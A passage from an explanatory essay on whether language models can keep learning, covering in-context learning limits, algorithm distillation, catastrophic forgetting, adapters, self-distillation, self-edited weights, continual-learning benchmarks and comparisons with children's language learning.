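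In a well-known 2024 test, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some translated sentences. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated examples, and very little from its explanations. This fits Byrnes's argument, since examples let a model attach new words to ideas it already has. But those models are now two years old, and the finding may not hold for current ones.

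### Can a model learn from its own notes?

The best reply in the discussion under Byrnes's post is that stored activations can do the job of updated weights. For each token it processes, every layer stores a key k and a value v, roughly a label and some content. Later tokens send out a query q and get back a mixture of the values whose keys match it. In a simplified transformer that leaves out one normalising step, the result is

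Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = Wq

Here W is a matrix that acts on q as a layer's ordinary weights would, and each new token adds to it. If the model writes a clear explanation of what a matrix is, its lower layers can store a useful representation of the concept, and every later pass can retrieve it.

That is correct, but what a layer stores depends only on the layers below it. The lower layers will store something useful only if the explanation is simple enough for them to interpret.

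The same commenter argued that chain of thought removes the depth limit, because conclusions from the upper layers are written out as text and become input to the lower layers. Byrnes answered that adding a chain of thought to the textbooks just makes a longer textbook. The textbooks presumably already include the fact that a matrix can represent a linear transformation. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass, to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

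But textbook authors write for humans. The commenter suggested that RL could teach a model to write explanations that work for the model itself. It might find analogies that suit its own lower layers, try several explanations, notice when one makes no sense, and replace it with a better one. This might be slow and messy, but so was the human development of linear algebra. Developers already reward models for writing notes that help with a later task. (A later section covers what happens on ARC-AGI-3 when a model's reasoning carries over from move to move.) The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, that RL is an inefficient way to teach it, and that a purpose-built learning algorithm might be necessary.

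Byrnes doesn't think RL would work either, because he doubts that blind search can find a learning algorithm. Even the more ambitious automatic searches choose among about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which amounts to only about 100 bits, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMs, because a blind search tests candidates one by one, whereas gradient descent computes a direction of improvement for billions of weights at once.

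Another reader observed that ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out eight hours of work in an unfamiliar codebase, which LLMs can now do. Byrnes replied that this isn't really learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by combining things they already knew. He may well be right, but his reply makes his claim hard to test on ordinary work, because almost any success can count as a new combination of old knowledge.

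Several readers attributed the limitation to the transformer rather than to imitation. A recurrent network feeds its internal state into the next step, so the depth of its computation grows with the length of the input. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle simulate another learner. But he expects that training would never find the right weights, and that the simulation would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the learner directly.

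One reader trained a small recurrent network on 50-step records of an algorithm that chooses among slot machines, and found that the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. The algorithm only has to keep counts and averages, so this result is weak evidence about learning that builds on itself.

LLMs can have some recurrence too. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained one to feed its top-layer activations back into the bottom layer instead of turning them into a token, which removes the 17-bit limit. This method did better than written reasoning on some logic puzzles and worse on school mathematics problems.

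### What complexity theory says

Computer scientists have made the depth limit precise by describing computations as circuits of simple gates, such as a gate that outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

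A transformer could be asked to find the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Complexity theorists generally believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If so, any given transformer that has to answer immediately will fail once the list is long enough. If it instead writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, every step is easy, and the length of the list hardly matters. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

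Byrnes wrote that his argument wouldn't change if the model used 10,000 passes and a chain of thought instead of one pass. That is wrong as a claim about what transformers can compute. Running a deep Q-network takes polynomial time, so a transformer with the right weights could write out every one of the network's updates.

In practice this would be absurd. Writing 680,000 new weights takes at least 680,000 tokens, and a million updates would take 680 billion, about 680,000 times DeepSeek's million-token window. The theorems also don't show that training would find the necessary weights. Byrnes grants that an LLM could imitate a computer step by step without understanding the program, but he doesn't count that as learning. So the theory refutes the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn something deep from its context, but leaves open whether a model could learn to do something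 similar within practical limits.

### Algorithm distillation

DeepMind had already tried to train a transformer to imitate a learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran RL algorithms on many small tasks and saved the full histories, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action:

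L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here h is the history of observations, actions and rewards so far, and o is the current observation. This is the LLM pretraining loss with actions in place of words. Because play improves over each history, the transformer should learn to predict actions that are slightly better than the ones before. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it new tasks.

In one task, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and observes only its own position. One hidden square gives a reward. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the rewarding square stays the same from one episode to the next. The transformer learned to explore, find the square and return to it. In a harder task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which could be placed in 81² = 6,561 combinations of positions. The transformer's training data included fewer than 2,000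 of these combinations, but it came close to the best possible score when tested mostly on new ones. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, failed to learn in most of the tasks.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a less exciting explanation. Dark Room tasks differ only in where the reward is, so an agent can do well with the simple rule of returning to where the last reward was, or wandering if there hasn't been one. This also explains why the transformer trained only on expert play failed. Every episode in its data ended in success, so it couldn't learn what to do after a failure.

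The rule accounts for Dark Room very well, but less well for another of the experiments, which used ten slot machines. In training, the odd-numbered machines were usually (95% of the time) the ones more likely to pay, while in testing the even-numbered ones were. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. Explaining that result takes a more general rule, such as "try them all and favour the ones that pay", but this rule still fits in a sentence. None of the tasks required the agent to use one discovery to make another.

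The transformer's memory was also short. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal method, and the tests on grid tasks ran for 1,000 episodes. With a four-episode window, the first 996 episodes would have dropped out of its context by the end.

### Does the student ever beat the teacher?

Laskin and colleagues reported that their transformer needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had learned from, but that the original algorithm ended up with slightly higher scores. Some of the transformer's speed came from how the researchers prepared its training data. The original algorithms used many copies of an agent that learned together, and each saved history followed a single copy, which seemed to improve quickly because it benefited from the experience of all the others. In a separate experiment with only one copy, the researchers kept only every tenth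 episode, so the transformer saw the improvement at ten times its real speed.

Later papers have led to similar arguments. In 2023 Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on one task's learning histories but scrambled the observations and actions, so that the model would have to learn something more general. A reader cited this as a counterexample to Byrnes's claim, pointing to a graph in which the transformer did far better than its teacher. Byrnes noticed that the graph covered only the teacher's first 31 episodes. The transformer had probably trained on later episodes, in which the teacher played much better. The reader agreed that the graph didn't show the transformer beating its teacher, but they still disagreed about another graph, which showed performance on different tasks.

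As a simple test, Byrnes suggests cutting off the training histories well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes beyond anything in them. He suspects that any paper with a success would have made it the headline. The absence of such a headline is weak evidence in his favour.

Training the student by RL works better. In 2023 DeepMind trained AdA, an agent with a transformer memory, on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. With its weights fixed, it could solve unfamiliar tasks by trial and error within minutes, about as quickly as people. Byrnes has said that nobody has demonstrated in-context RL in the sense that matters. AdA is the best reason to doubt that, because it experimented and used the results. But each task was short, and all drew on the same kinds of objects and rules.

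OmniRL, a more recent system, learned from many randomly generated decision problems and then adapted to standard RL tests it hadn't trained on. It did not outperform good agents trained on those tests in the ordinary way.

*Automating Continual Learning* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) describes an approach between learning in weights and learning in activations. Its networks modify some of their own weights while in use, and are trained to do well on both old and new tasks. They learned an update method that prevented catastrophic forgetting on small image-recognition problems. No programmer wrote this method, whereas Byrnes thinks somebody will have to write one. However, the result is far from showing that a network could learn linear algebra this way.

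### Models from before 1931

Developers can approximate Byrnes's thought experiment by training a model only on old text. In February 2026 Hassabis proposed a more ambitious version, which would train a model on what people knew by 1911 and test whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the test closest to the textbook experiment. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, so its training data contained nothing about programming languages. The researchers gave talkie and some smaller models of the same kind a few short Python programs as examples, then asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

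Levine and colleagues found that the models solved some problems, but every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. The best answer came after talkie saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Asked for the decoding function, it copied the code and changed a plus to a minus. The researchers think this suggests that it understood the idea of an inverse. Results improved slowly but steadily with the size of the training run, and remained far below those of modern models of the same design.

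Byrnes would predict this, but one would also expect it of any small model. Talkie's training text was less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model, and much of it contained scanning errors. Talkie's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a description of the model on the site Hugging Face. A Python textbook wouldn't fit, so talkie had to learn from examples without explanations.

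It is also hard to keep modern text out of the training data. Talkie learned some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations because modern introductions and misdated documents slipped through the filter. Such leaks matter less when testing a model on Python than when testing whether it can predict history. *A Language Model from 1913 (2026)* checks for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising a description of each event is to a model and whether the model can answer a question about the event. Surprise should rise for events after the training cutoff, as it did for the models tested, and a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak.

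Attempts at discovery have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about the falling-lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its other answers imitated old physics prose.

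RL may help. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a version of a pre-1900 model trained to explain why 19th-century physics can't account for certain observations. It scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version did better. The score is hard to interpret because the developer knew which observations would turn out to matter and chose them for the model, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which ones mattered.

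*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested a model with 110 million weights, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases close to the idea of a moving Earth, but it never reasoned its way to that idea. The phrases were probably chance combinations of ordinary language, because a model trained only on general texts produced them more often than one with extra training on Earth-centred astronomy. A model this small can barely keep an explanation going for several sentences, so the failure is weak evidence about larger models.

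### How much of the claim survives

Byrnes's claim about pure imitation is well supported. A single pass through a transformer can't perform a long chain of updates that depend on one another, and nobody has clearly shown that a transformer trained on the record of a learner can keep improving past the end of that record. But the claim applies to a model that imitates actions and writes nothing down, and developers in 2026 don't use LLMs that way.

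Byrnes's claim is a prediction when applied to models trained with RL to write long, useful chains of thought. It is most plausible for subjects like linear algebra, whose many unfamiliar concepts depend on one another, and least plausible for a new programming library or a client's filing system. A proper test would need a model of current size trained on text that excludes one whole subject, with a context window large enough for textbooks on it. Researchers would give one copy the textbooks in context, update the weights of another copy on the same books, and compare their answers to problems that go beyond the books. If the two did about equally well, Byrnes would be wrong about the most important part of his argument. He said in March that nobody had tried this, probably because filtering out a subject that thoroughly and training a large model from scratch would be expensive.

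The answer may matter less for AI research than for science in general, because the main concepts of AI research are already in the pretraining text. Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps training on its own output, since its weights would change. He would count that as real continual learning, although he doubts that LLMs could use it to teach themselves new concepts.

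## Can language models keep learning by changing their weights?

The simplest way to keep changing a model's weights is to continue gradient descent after release, using data from its use. Developers mostly avoid this because new training tends to erase old skills and, over a long enough period, can make a network less able to learn.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting can occur in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network scores an email's urgency by adding one weight if the word "invoice" appears and another if "overdue" appears. Both weights start at zero.

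1. In task A, emails with both words are urgent and should score 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each.
2. In task B, emails with only "invoice" are routine and should score 0. Training lowers the "invoice" weight to 0 and leaves the other alone.
3. The developer tests task A again, and an overdue invoice now scores 0.5.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both tasks, but the loss for task B includes nothing to preserve performance on task A. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, a later version of Irie and colleagues' work on self-modifying networks, makes the same point about real networks. Those that forget the first of two tasks can typically do well on both if they train on both together, so lack of capacity isn't the basic cause of forgetting.

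The other problem is that continued training can make a network worse at learning. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had RL agents cycle through a series of Atari games, and the agents lost their ability to learn to play well. Over time, fewer of the network's units were active, and the gradients shrank. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always 0, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. Abbas and colleagues had success with making each unit output both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so that one of the two is nearly always active.

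In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a simple linear model. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline, which is why Sutton wants OaK to keep introducing new random units.

### Did the field study the wrong problem?

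Andrew Lampinen, who studies learning in people and machines, thinks researchers spent years on problems caused partly by using small networks. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* he points out that the classic experiments trained networks with a few layers on many tasks. In larger networks, learning one task interferes less with others, and pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from random weights.

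Part of the reason is that gradients from different tasks overlap less in wide networks. In the email example, training on either task changes the "invoice" weight. Two random directions in a space of n weights overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred weights and 0.001 for a million. Real gradients aren't random, so the benefit is smaller than this. Some forgetting can also be reversed by retraining the output layers, because information about the old task often survives in the earlier layers.

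Lampinen's best evidence is that LLMs work even though the stages of their training use very different data. If each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one, no chatbot would function.

That argument is sound but limited, because developers choose the order of the stages, mix the data carefully and discard runs that go wrong. A model learning on the job would get its data in whatever order users supplied it. Scale doesn't always help, either. In 2023 Yun Luo and colleagues found that among LLMs with one to seven billion weights, larger ones forgot more during a series of fine-tuning tasks, possibly because they had more ability to lose.

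Lampinen considers cumulative learning the weakest point of current LLMs. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. LLMs have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they don't reliably learn an entirely new domain as quickly as that experience would suggest. Cumulative learning is close to what Byrnes means by building new understanding on old. Unlike Byrnes, Lampinen doesn't think an AI necessarily needs this ability, since LLMs already seem to have produced new insights without it.

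### Replay

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, as the hippocampus seems to do when it replays memories to the cortex. Gradient descent still adjusts all the weights, but the loss covers both the old and new tasks. If the email developer alternates between tasks A and B, training fully on each in turn, the error on A after each round falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. The weights approach the solution that works for both tasks.

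Replay works well, but it requires keeping the old examples. The stored set grows with every task and may contain private material that a company has promised to delete. People who download an open model usually can't replay its pretraining text, because few developers publish that text.

Developers can reduce forgetting without stored examples by penalising changes in the model's predictions, as they often do in RL. RL can also reduce forgetting because it trains a model on its own attempts. The model already gave those attempts fairly high probability, so its weights don't need to change much. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which surveys about two hundred methods and benchmarks, cites reports that RL of this kind causes less forgetting than training on supplied examples, but also a finding that RL causes severe forgetting over a long sequence of tasks.

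### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights W, the network uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is a matrix with d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one of the matrices in each layer has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns. With r = 8, the counts are:

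- **Original matrix:** 2,304 × 9,216 = 21,233,664 weights
- **Adapter:** 8 × (2,304 + 9,216) = 92,160 weights

So the adapter is 0.43% of the size of the matrix it corrects. Adapters like this for all 26 layers contain 2.4 million numbers in total, which take up about five megabytes at two bytes per number.

B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing. Gradient descent then adjusts A and B on the new material. If the result is bad, the developer can remove the adapter to recover the original model.

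While an adapter is switched on, however, it affects every answer, including answers on unrelated subjects. Its small size also limits what it can learn. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that adapters generally learned less than ordinary fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but also forgot less. A model that worked for years would collect many adapters and would need some way to choose between them or combine them.

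### Doc-to-LoRA

Training an adapter for every document takes time. The Japanese company Sakana AI has built a second network that writes the adapter directly. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, start from a slower method called context distillation, in which a model learns to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. For a document c, a question x and an answer y, training minimises

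KL( P(y | x, c) ‖ P′(y | x) )

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. P is the original model with the document in its context window, and P′ is the adapted model without it. When the researchers had to generate practice questions about a passage first, this took more than 100 seconds.

Their second network has 309 million weights. It takes in the original model's activations as it reads a document and outputs the matrices A and B. The researchers trained it with the same loss on about 3.2 million documents, most of them paired with ten generated questions. The trained network produces an adapter in under a second. On a standard reading comprehension test, the adapted Gemma model reached 82.5% of the score that the original got with the passage in its prompt.

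The system had mixed results on long documents. In one test, it recalled a four-digit number hidden in filler text almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of Gemma's context window. On real long documents, it reached 86% of the original model's score on one benchmark but only about half on two others.

It also damaged the model's existing knowledge. When the researchers replaced the passage with a one-line instruction to be a useful assistant, the system scored 0.10 on the unrelated questions, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary model given the same instruction. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training data was.

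Doc-to-LoRA quickly stores what a model has read, but it doesn't make the model better at reading. The second network produces the adapter from a frozen model's activations, so if that model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, the second network gets little useful information from the activations. The system also processes the parts of a long document independently, so what it stores from chapter one can't help it read chapter two. A student who studies the book for weeks, by contrast, uses the earlier chapters to understand the later ones.

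### Learning from its own output

Context distillation is a form of self-distillation, because the teacher and student are the same model with different information. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a model skills. The teacher sees a worked example that the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. As in RL, the student is trained on its own text, but it gets feedback on every token. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. The method fails if the worked example doesn't help the model in context, because the teacher's predictions are then no better than the student's.

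A model can also write its own training text. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and gradient descent then trains an adapter on this text. If the passage says that a dam opened in 1936, the model might write that the dam was already running when the Second World War began. Training on that sentence prepares the model for a question the passage doesn't answer directly. An outer round of RL rewards the model for writing text that leads to better answers after training.

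Before seeing a set of passages, the 7-billion-weight model in SEAL's main experiment correctly answered 32.7% of questions about them. Training on the passages themselves raised its accuracy to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes to the training text raised accuracy to 39.7%. After RL on note-writing, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. How a fact is expressed evidently matters a great deal when a model learns by changing its weights. But as the model was trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell.

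### Fast and slow weights

Lampinen suspects that LLMs may be missing something more basic. They learn in training and within a context window, with a hard boundary between the two, whereas synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes removing the boundary. It treats a network and its training algorithm as a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each with its own gradients and stream of information.

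Different blocks of the network update at different rates. If one block updates every thousand tokens and another every million, the fast block can adapt to the current conversation, while the slow one changes only in response to what a thousand of the fast block's updates have in common. The hippocampus and cortex divide learning in a similar way. Google's test network, Hope, predicted text somewhat better than ordinary transformers of the same size, but the published models had at most about a billion weights.

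Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported stronger evidence for fast weights in late 2025. Their 3-billion-weight model keeps training on the text it is reading, storing the context in some of its weights instead of keeping activations for every token. It benefited as much from longer contexts as a standard transformer, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse than the transformer at finding one exact detail in a long text. The weights also return to their starting values for the next document, so the method improves the model's short-term memory but doesn't let it retain what it learns from one document to the next.

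### A model that edits its own weights

All these methods either change weights by gradient descent or use gradient descent to train a network that changes them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session, and blocked every call that would compute a gradient. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, had to work out what was wrong and write code that edited its weights to fix it. It could run itself up to twenty times per session for tests such as comparing its answers with and without an edit.

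In eight sessions that ended with a check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the next best raised it by 4.0 points. The researchers had planned this test in advance, with eight answers to each problem, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gains.

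But the model didn't learn any mathematics. Many of its answers hit a limit of 16,384 tokens before it finished, and some repeated one sentence hundreds of times. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of one type. That setting helps determine how quickly the layer's running memory fades. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, probably because the model could escape from loops more easily.

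In a second experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which reduced the model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model examined the damaged copy, found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33%. The smaller models in the family couldn't do either task, and those with 4 and 9 billion weights mostly added random noise to themselves and broke.

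Fan and colleagues describe self-rewriting as a step towards a model that upgrades itself throughout its life. But each session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones and the gains didn't accumulate. Adjusting a setting is also far easier than directly writing a new concept into billions of weights, which nobody has shown a model doing.

### Measuring continual learning

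A strong model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once without. The gain is

(score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%.

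The benchmark has six subjects, from disease forecasting to poker. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have misleading names, and it scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the names and some formats change, so a good learner has to notice that part of what it knows is out of date.

| System | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
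| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Keeping everything in the context window worked at least as well as the specialised memory systems, some of which retained early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them. The margins of error are several points, so the order near the top means little, and every model in the table is now several releases old. The benchmark also gives no human score. Its task sequences favour keeping everything in context because they run to tens of problems, which a large context window can often hold. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights.

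In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) focus on how tasks relate to one another. They build sequences of tasks in which code, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are designed to be useful later, and compare them with sequences without that guarantee. The designed sequences separated good memory systems from bad ones much more clearly. On the other sequences, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made an agent worse.

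*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, in order of difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely between models. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents get better at machine learning research from one project to the next, by measuring how earlier experience changes their starting point, what they explore and their final result. A small gain on such a test would be hard to interpret, because the agent might already have known most of the projects' lessons or might have failed to learn them.

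None of this settles whether notes or weight updates are the better way to learn. *Continual-ARC* found no study that compares the two on recurring tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tests both under the same procedure. It suggests combining them by using RLVR to teach an agent to make better use of its stored experience.

### Can a model teach itself new concepts?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes left open whether a program could gather data and train an LLM on it in a loop. If that worked, he wrote, the learning would come from the program that runs the training, not from imitation. His stronger claim is that LLMs can't invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights in a closed loop, with no person supplying ideas or teaching material.

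A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and trains on its own answers without any selection. A "yes" pushes its internal score for "yes" up by 0.3 and a "no" pushes it down by 0.7, in units of the step size. The average push is

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

On average, any model learns nothing from training on its own unselected output, whatever the text, and chance errors build up over many rounds. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on text produced by the previous one, unusual content disappears first and the output eventually turns to nonsense. A model that trains on its own output therefore needs some way to separate good output from bad.

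In mathematics and programming, a computer can do this. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, in which an LLM sets itself programming puzzles, tries to solve them and learns from the results by RL. A Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is one minus its success rate, so a puzzle that it solves in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. The researchers supplied no puzzles beyond a trivial first example, and the model still improved at both programming and mathematics. AlphaProof's 100 million self-generated proofs are a larger example.

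Both systems train on their own discoveries in a loop, so a blanket claim that LLMs can't do this would be false. Byrnes can answer that they got better at using concepts they already had. Absolute Zero started from a model that had read an enormous amount of code, and the puzzles it set were exercises rather than new ideas. (A later section covers whether recent AI results contain new concepts.)

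DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, isn't an LLM, but it is the clearest example of a program that invents concepts and learns to use them by changing its weights. It solves a set of small programming problems, looks for code fragments that many solutions share, and turns the most useful ones into new functions. It then trains a neural network to recognise when to use these functions, which helps it solve harder problems, and repeats the cycle. Given problems based on physical laws, it first developed concepts from vector algebra, such as the dot product, and then used them to express the laws.

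DreamCoder keeps a new function if it makes the whole collection of solutions shorter to write down. So in at least some fields, a program can measure whether a concept is useful. Nothing obvious prevents developers from adding a similar test to an LLM's training. However, people wrote DreamCoder's problems and chose its starting functions, and its concepts were small. In business strategy or a new science, it may take years to find out whether a concept is useful. Byrnes's claim is most plausible in fields like these, where it is also hardest to test.

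### Learning from one model to the next

Another view is that whether a single model can keep learning matters less than it seems, because developers train each new version partly on records of earlier versions at work, so the series as a whole already keeps learning. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 4.6 in February 2026 and 4.7 in April. At that pace, developers could train lessons from one version into the next within months.

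The coding company Cursor has made the interval far shorter. In September 2025 it described training its code-suggestion model on users' reactions, with about two hours between updates. In its example, a suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. With these rewards, the model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2026 Cursor extended the method to its coding agent, with updates as often as every five hours.

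This does count as learning from deployment that changes the weights, but it depends on quick, clear reactions from many users. OpenAI and Anthropic have also excluded business customers' data from training by default, so much of the most specialised experience never reaches the next model. The loop also isn't closed in Byrnes's sense while people choose the data and design the training. As AI takes over more of that work, successive models will become a test of his claim.

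By late 2026, companies had mostly given general-purpose assistants memory outside the weights, in the form of saved facts about the user, instruction files, written skills and searchable records of past sessions. In November, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as "trained once and frozen". No leading company had announced an assistant whose weights keep changing for each customer.

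*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume, and that AGI could arrive sooner if current techniques scale up. These techniques look more promising than they did two years ago, but their developers have mostly tested them on small models, short sequences or one kind of task. Some of the remaining obstacles are practical. Millions of users can share one set of weights on the same chips, and personal versions would need little storage if each were an adapter of a few megabytes. But a company that can thoroughly test one new model every few months has no comparable way to test a million models that are each changing differently.

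## How much less experience do humans need?

The claim that humans need far less experience than AI systems could refer to the data needed to train a learner from scratch, the data a trained learner needs for a new task, or the computing and money each task uses. People on both sides of the debate often switch between these meanings without noticing. A 16-year-old may learn to drive in 50 hours, but only after 16 years of learning about objects, streets and other people. Comparing those 50 hours with an LLM's whole pretraining counts the LLM's earlier learning but leaves out the teenager's.

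Humans are still far better than LLMs at learning from scratch. But between March and September 2026, the best LLMs went from very bad at learning an unfamiliar game to better than most people.

### Words heard and tokens read

In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported that young children in day-long recordings of American families heard about 12,300 words a day from nearby adults, or about 4.5 million a year. At that rate, a child would hear nearly 60 million words by age 13. Researchers often use 100 million as a generous round number.

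DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is roughly 25 trillion words:

25 trillion ÷ 100 million = 250,000

This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model ends up knowing much more than a 13-year-old about law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of languages. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained on one million to 30 billion words. The networks needed only 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammar they would ever learn, but they needed billions to learn common-sense knowledge.

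The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a network can learn language from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 10 million or 100 million words, from sources such as speech to children, subtitles and storybooks. GPT-BERT, from two researchers at the University of Oslo, won the text tracks in 2024. It learned both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones.

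One of the tests presents pairs of sentences, such as "the keys to the cabinet are missing" and "the keys to the cabinet is missing", and counts how often the network assigns the correct one a higher probability. GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 89%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as where things are and what people want, it scored only 55% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%.

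So a network can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but hardly anything about what the words refer to. Even the grammar result overstates how efficiently the network learns, because it read its text many times. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better, and in 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

Children also see, touch and move things. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes in total. By this measure, the child has had about as much data as DeepSeek's LLM, whose 33 trillion tokens come to about 130 terabytes at four bytes each.

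But children who are blind from birth still learn to talk on a broadly similar schedule, so the amount of visual data children receive can't be what lets them learn language from so few words. Much of that data is also repetitive. It better explains how children learn about the physical world, where the BabyLM networks do worst.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 61 hours of video, and the speech recorded with it, from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The network learned to match words with what was on screen. When it had to choose which of four pictures showed a named object, it was right 62% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours, and the network remained far short of a two-year-old's command of language.

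### Starting from nothing in games and puzzles

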